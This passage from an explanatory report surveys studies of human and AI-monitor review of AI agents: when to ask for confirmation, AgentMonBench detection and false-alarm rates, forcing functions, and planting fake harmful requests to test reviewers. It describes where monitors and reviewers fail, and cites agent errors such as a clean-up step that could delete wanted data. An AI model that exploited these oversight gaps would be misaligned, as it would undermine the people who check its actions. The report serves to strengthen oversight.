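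b·s·Δc·H > (1−b)·g·Δf·L

The symbols b, H and L have the same meanings as in the earlier cost model. The agent hedges on a share s of harmful actions and a share g of acceptable ones. A hedge raises the catch rate by Δc and the false rejection rate by Δf.

Kim's experiment gives rough values for these effects, if wrong answers stand in for harmful actions. A first-person hedge made people 8.4 percentage points more likely to reject a wrong answer and 3.0 points more likely to reject a right one. With the invented costs from before, adding this hedge to every request would gain the company $0.42 per request by catching more harmful actions but lose it $0.60 through more false rejections. To break even, the agent would have to hedge at least 1.4 times as often on harmful actions as on acceptable ones. Impersonal hedges raised rejection of wrong answers by 15.2 points and of right answers by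 11.7, so the ratio would have to be at least 3.1.

Suppose an agent hedges on 20% of acceptable actions and reviewers notice only whether it hedges. With an AUROC of 0.53, like GPT-5's when told to hedge, the agent would hedge on 26% of harmful actions. That is 1.3 times as often as on acceptable ones, which is too little for either kind of hedge to be worthwhile. With an AUROC of 0.82, like Claude Sonnet 4's, it would hedge on 84% of harmful actions, or 4.2 times as often, which is enough for both kinds to be worthwhile.

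These AUROCs come from trivia-style questions, where the model's confidence only has to reflect whether it can recall a fact. An agent that has misunderstood "old branches" may have no uncertainty to express. The effects of the hedges were measured on people who saw only eight questions, and a reviewer who sees "I'm not sure" dozens of times a day may stop noticing it.

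## Trials of ways to improve review

Researchers have tried adding hedges to the text a reviewer reads, as well as changing when the agent asks, what evidence it points to and how much a person must think before accepting. Several of these trials measured only time or satisfaction, so a good result doesn't always mean that people caught more mistakes.

### Choosing when to ask

If an agent asks for confirmation only at the end, an early mistake can affect the rest of the task, but checking every step may take longer than doing the task by hand. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model that places checks at intermediate points in the task.

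They began by watching eight people use existing agents. Someone who noticed a wrong result usually went back to the beginning, looked through the steps until they found the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. The model adds up the expected time for all this:

T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + V(m − 1)]

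Here i is the last step the user confirmed, j is the next step at which the agent asks, and m runs over the steps from i + 1 to j. V(k) is the shortest expected time to finish the task from step k. A program works backwards from the end of the task to find the best next check from each starting point.

In the study's shopping task, for example, the agent took eight steps of 20 seconds each. If it makes a mistake at step 2 and asks the user to check only after step 8, it has to redo seven steps. If it also asks after step 4, it redoes only three, which saves 80 seconds but adds a short check. If the mistake comes at step 8, the agent redoes one step either way, and the extra check only shortens the user's search for the mistake, which can start at step 5.

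Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the model's checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when the agent asked only at the end. Most of the saving came from tasks with early mistakes, where the checks cut the time by about 29%. When the mistake came late, the checks increased the time by 4.5%. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the extra checks.

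The study compared the model's schedule only with a single check at the end, so evenly spaced checks might have worked just as well. It also didn't measure whether people caught more mistakes, though 83% of participants agreed that the checks helped prevent harmful errors.

The model assumes that people recognise a mistake whenever the agent asks. In the preliminary study, they missed an existing error in five of 40 trials. Extra checks could make such a miss worse, because the model treats everything before a confirmed step as correct. A user who later notices a problem will start searching after the point where the mistake occurred.

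Time is also the wrong thing to minimise for many approval requests. An agent can redo a step in a shopping task, but it may not be able to restore a deleted branch. If an agent were right on 99.9% of steps, a schedule that only minimised time would rarely include an extra check, even just before a deletion. Zhou and colleagues leave mandatory checks before high-stakes actions to future work.

### Predicting when users will step in

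Another way to time the questions is to learn from users' behaviour. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) had 20 people each do 20 tasks with a web agent, producing a dataset of 400 sessions called CowCorpus. People took over to correct mistakes, to deal with web pages the agent couldn't handle, or to act on a preference they had left out, such as a brand of toothpaste.

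The researchers trained language models to predict at each step whether the user would intervene. The best model was right at 85.3% of steps, the same accuracy as always predicting no intervention, but it did predict some interventions. Its F1 score, which combines the share of interventions it predicted with the share of its predicted interventions that happened, was 0.30 out of 1. Predicting an intervention at every step would have scored 0.26.

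Guo and colleagues then built an agent that asked only when a model expected the user to step in. Sixteen people tried it, and their ratings on control, effort, speed and similar matters averaged 36.8% higher than the original agent's ratings. Only four of the 16 had used the original agent, so the comparison is mostly between different people at different times. Those four may also have liked the original agent more than the users who did not return.

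The trial didn't count the errors that people caught, and there is reason to doubt that this method would raise the catch rate, because the models learn from the moments when users stepped in. If a user overlooked a harmful action, the training data records it as a step where the agent was right to carry on. An agent trained this way could learn not to prompt users about the actions they tend to miss. Guo and colleagues also had to leave out the users who never stepped in, although these may be the people who most need a prompt.

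### Pointing to decisions the user never saw

A monitor can avoid this problem if it looks for important decisions whether or not the user would have noticed them. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested how well language models do this with a benchmark called AgentMonBench. It has three parts with 100 examples each:

- **SpecGAP:** the researchers removed requirements from a project's documentation, and the monitor had to find the choices in the code that the documentation no longer covered.
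- **SilentSwap:** they made five changes to each project so that it no longer did what its documentation described, although it still passed its original tests.
- **FeedbackTrace:** they took real coding sessions and cut each one off just before the user objected to something. The monitor had to identify the decision behind the objection and cite the evidence for it.

In one FeedbackTrace session, the agent had written a clean-up step that could delete data the user wanted to keep.

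On these real sessions, eight models scored between 0.26 and 0.51 out of 1 for identifying the decision, and cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions. Sun and colleagues then sorted each record into groups of related requests, actions and responses before giving it to the monitor. Identification scores rose for seven of the eight models, but the best was still only 0.52. The models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 37% to 61% of the sorted sessions.

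These tests were easier in one respect, because the monitor's instructions said that every session contained a decision worth raising. In a separate test, three models had to determine whether a session contained such a decision. Half of the 100 sessions did.

| Monitor | Raw record: found | Raw record: false alarms | Sorted record: found | Sorted record: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 88% | 94% | 84% |
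| Kimi K3 | 50% | 40% | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 36% | 54% | 16% |

With the raw record, the monitors could barely tell the two kinds of session apart (d′ was between 0.1 and 0.3). Sorting the record raised d′ to between 0.6 and 1.1. Each percentage is based on only 50 sessions, but d′ rose for all three models. The monitors did better on planted code changes. With the sorted record, GLM-5.3 flagged 76% of the altered projects and 12% of the unaltered ones.

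False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use. If one session in 20 contained a decision worth raising, GLM-5.3 would correctly flag 2.7% of all sessions and wrongly flag 15.2%, so only about 15% of its alerts would be right. Users might soon stop reading them.

Showing the monitor more of the record would not have fixed its mistakes on the real sessions. Sun and colleagues examined the same three models' failures, and in every case the monitor had been shown the relevant events but misjudged them. Some of the programmers who supervised a coding agent similarly saw output that exposed a defect and accepted it.

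The benchmark scores only the monitors' findings and doesn't measure what reviewers do with them. The closest thing to a practical trial is a set of five research tasks, each of which OpenAI's Codex agent did once with the review tools and once without. In one task, Codex without the tools chose the highest-scoring configuration, which scored 90 out of 120 compared with 86 for the original. With the tools, it found that eight of the 80 extra training examples came from the data used for scoring, told the user and kept the original configuration.

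Codex disclosed the key problem in all five tasks with the tools and in none without them. But the researchers chose tasks that contained a problem and ran each version once, so the results don't show how often the tools would help or raise a false alarm. They also don't show whether people would make better decisions with the extra information.

### Making people think first

A reviewer may have all the evidence and still accept the agent's proposal without thinking about it. A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts this habit, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three in an experiment with 199 people:

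- People saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- They made their own decision first and could change it afterwards.
- They waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.

Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient that had the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of the pictures. The comparison group saw the AI's suggestion and explanation straight away.

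When the AI was wrong, 64% of people in the comparison group chose the ingredient it suggested, compared with 48% under the forcing designs. The share who chose the right ingredient rose from 8% in the comparison group to 27% under the forcing designs. People without AI got 49% right on the same pictures, so the forcing designs undid only part of the harm. The three designs did not differ reliably from each other.

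People were about equally accurate with forcing (57%) and without it (56%) across all the pictures, including those where the AI was right. These averages suggest that forcing lowered accuracy by roughly five percentage points when the AI was right.

In the earlier cost example, this trade-off means that forcing people to think about every request would lose the company money. Catching 16 percentage points more of the harmful actions would prevent $0.80 of harm per request, but rejecting five points more of the acceptable ones would cost about $1.00, and a 30-second wait would add as much as $0.75. If one request in 200 were harmful instead of one in 1,000, the gain would be $4.00 and the cost about $1.75, so it makes more sense to force people to think only about risky actions.

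People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the immediate suggestions (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). On average, they also rated the forcing designs slightly lower for trust and willingness to use the system, but these differences could be due to chance. People who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more from forcing when they had to get the whole replacement right.

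### Reducing one error and increasing the other

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three other ways to make people more careful. The 400 participants answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated, from photographs, how many chickpeas or jelly beans were in two jars. They answered, saw a language model's advice and answered again. The advice on the logic questions was wrong half the time.

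One group saw a fixed reminder to verify the advice. A second group saw highlights on the words the model had assigned a low probability. A third group saw the model's reasoning but had to work out the model's answer themselves. The table shows results for logic questions where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

| How the advice appeared | Followed wrong advice | Ignored right advice |
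|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% |
| With a reminder to verify | 44% | 29% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| With the answer left out | 37% | 42% |

Highlighting made people reject more advice, both right and wrong, and barely improved their ability to tell the two apart. The increase in ignored right advice could be due to chance, but the jar task gives clearer evidence of a trade-off. When the researchers left out the final answer in that task, the share of people who moved towards harmful advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who ignored helpful advice rose from 9% to 33%.

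Only the reminder reduced both errors on the logic questions. The improvement was barely statistically significant, even without correction for multiple comparisons, and it did not appear in the jar task. Participants saw the reminder at most four times, and a reviewer who saw it on every approval request would probably learn to ignore it, as people seem to have done with common browser warnings.

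All three changes made people rate the advice as less helpful. Highlighting also made the advice seem less accurate and left people less confident. Yet on the logic questions, people's confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or ignored advice than after they chose correctly. Bo and colleagues' results therefore give little reason to judge such changes by how users feel about them.

### Questions about the agent's plan

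The forcing experiments above used advice on puzzles and meals. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested people on plans that an AI had made for writing tasks, which is closer to reviewing an agent's work. Each of 214 people reviewed five plans and the finished draft for each, and three of the plans contained a planted error. For example, the plan for tidying up the minutes of a council meeting left out an essential step.

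Before giving a final verdict, one group of participants had to say what a step in the plan assumed. A second group had to say what would happen if the most important step changed or failed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth only clicked "proceed".

Some people were asked to identify an assumption and others to imagine a failure, but neither group differed reliably from those who just clicked "proceed" in how many faulty plans they accepted. The main comparison therefore doesn't show that the questions helped. People who identified an assumption did accept fewer faulty plans than people who imagined a failure. People found answering both questions more helpful than only identifying an assumption, but it did not make them more accurate.

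In the paper's adjusted analysis, people who identified an assumption had lower odds of an accurate verdict than those who clicked "proceed" (odds ratio 0.45). The analysis also shows higher accuracy on the faulty plans than on the sound ones, the opposite of the raw results. The researchers may have coded accuracy the wrong way round. If so, the adjusted result would favour identifying assumptions, but it is not good evidence either way until Ghosh and colleagues clear this up.

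None of these forcing experiments asked people to approve consequential actions by an agent. The designs would also need some adaptation, because a user can't easily decide on a command before seeing it. An agent could instead show the command and hold back its reasons until the user had written down what they thought the command would do.

### Planted requests

Reviewers might still stop paying attention after hundreds of harmless requests, however well each request is designed. Airport screeners face a similar problem because weapons are very rare in luggage. Their software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then shows the screener whether they spotted them. A company could similarly mix fake harmful requests in with the real ones, as long as nothing runs when a reviewer clicks "allow" on a fake.

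*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that companies add known-bad outputs to the outputs that reviewers are asked to approve, and record how many the reviewers catch. It also suggests limiting each reviewer's workload and reserving some decisions for people so that they keep their skills. The paper does not test these proposals.

Planted requests could raise the catch rate by making harmful requests less rare. When one request in 1,000 is harmful, the earlier reviewer with a d′ of 2 who tries to be right as often as possible catches less than 1% of harmful requests. If planted requests raised the harmful share to 2%, this reviewer would catch 17%. At 10%, the reviewer would catch 46%, with a false rejection rate of only about 2%. The catch rate may rise less for real reviewers, especially if they learn to recognise the planted requests or if those requests contain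 only familiar kinds of harm.

The results would also show a company how good its reviewers are, which an approval log can't. Estimates for individuals would be rough. If someone catches 12 of 20 planted requests, their true catch rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%. Pooling the results for a whole team would give a much better estimate of the team's overall catch rate.

The experiments with agents have used planted actions to measure reviewers but not to improve them. Even measurement is rare in practice. AI companies use automatic monitors to check their agents' research work, and staff review what the monitors flag. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that no one has run or made public a test of those reviewers comparable to the tests of the monitors. The paper proposes scoring reviewers on how well they detect threats, since they may be the last check when a monitor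 fails.

Reviewer training is also untested with agents, and older research found that it did not prevent automation bias. Feedback on people's own mistakes may work better than general warnings. The programmers who supervised a coding agent resolved more silent defects after seeing their results, though practice may explain some of the gain. A company could test feedback by planting the same harmful requests for two randomly chosen groups of reviewers and telling only one group what it had missed. It would then need to compare how well each group caught new kinds of harmful request and how many acceptable requests each rejected.
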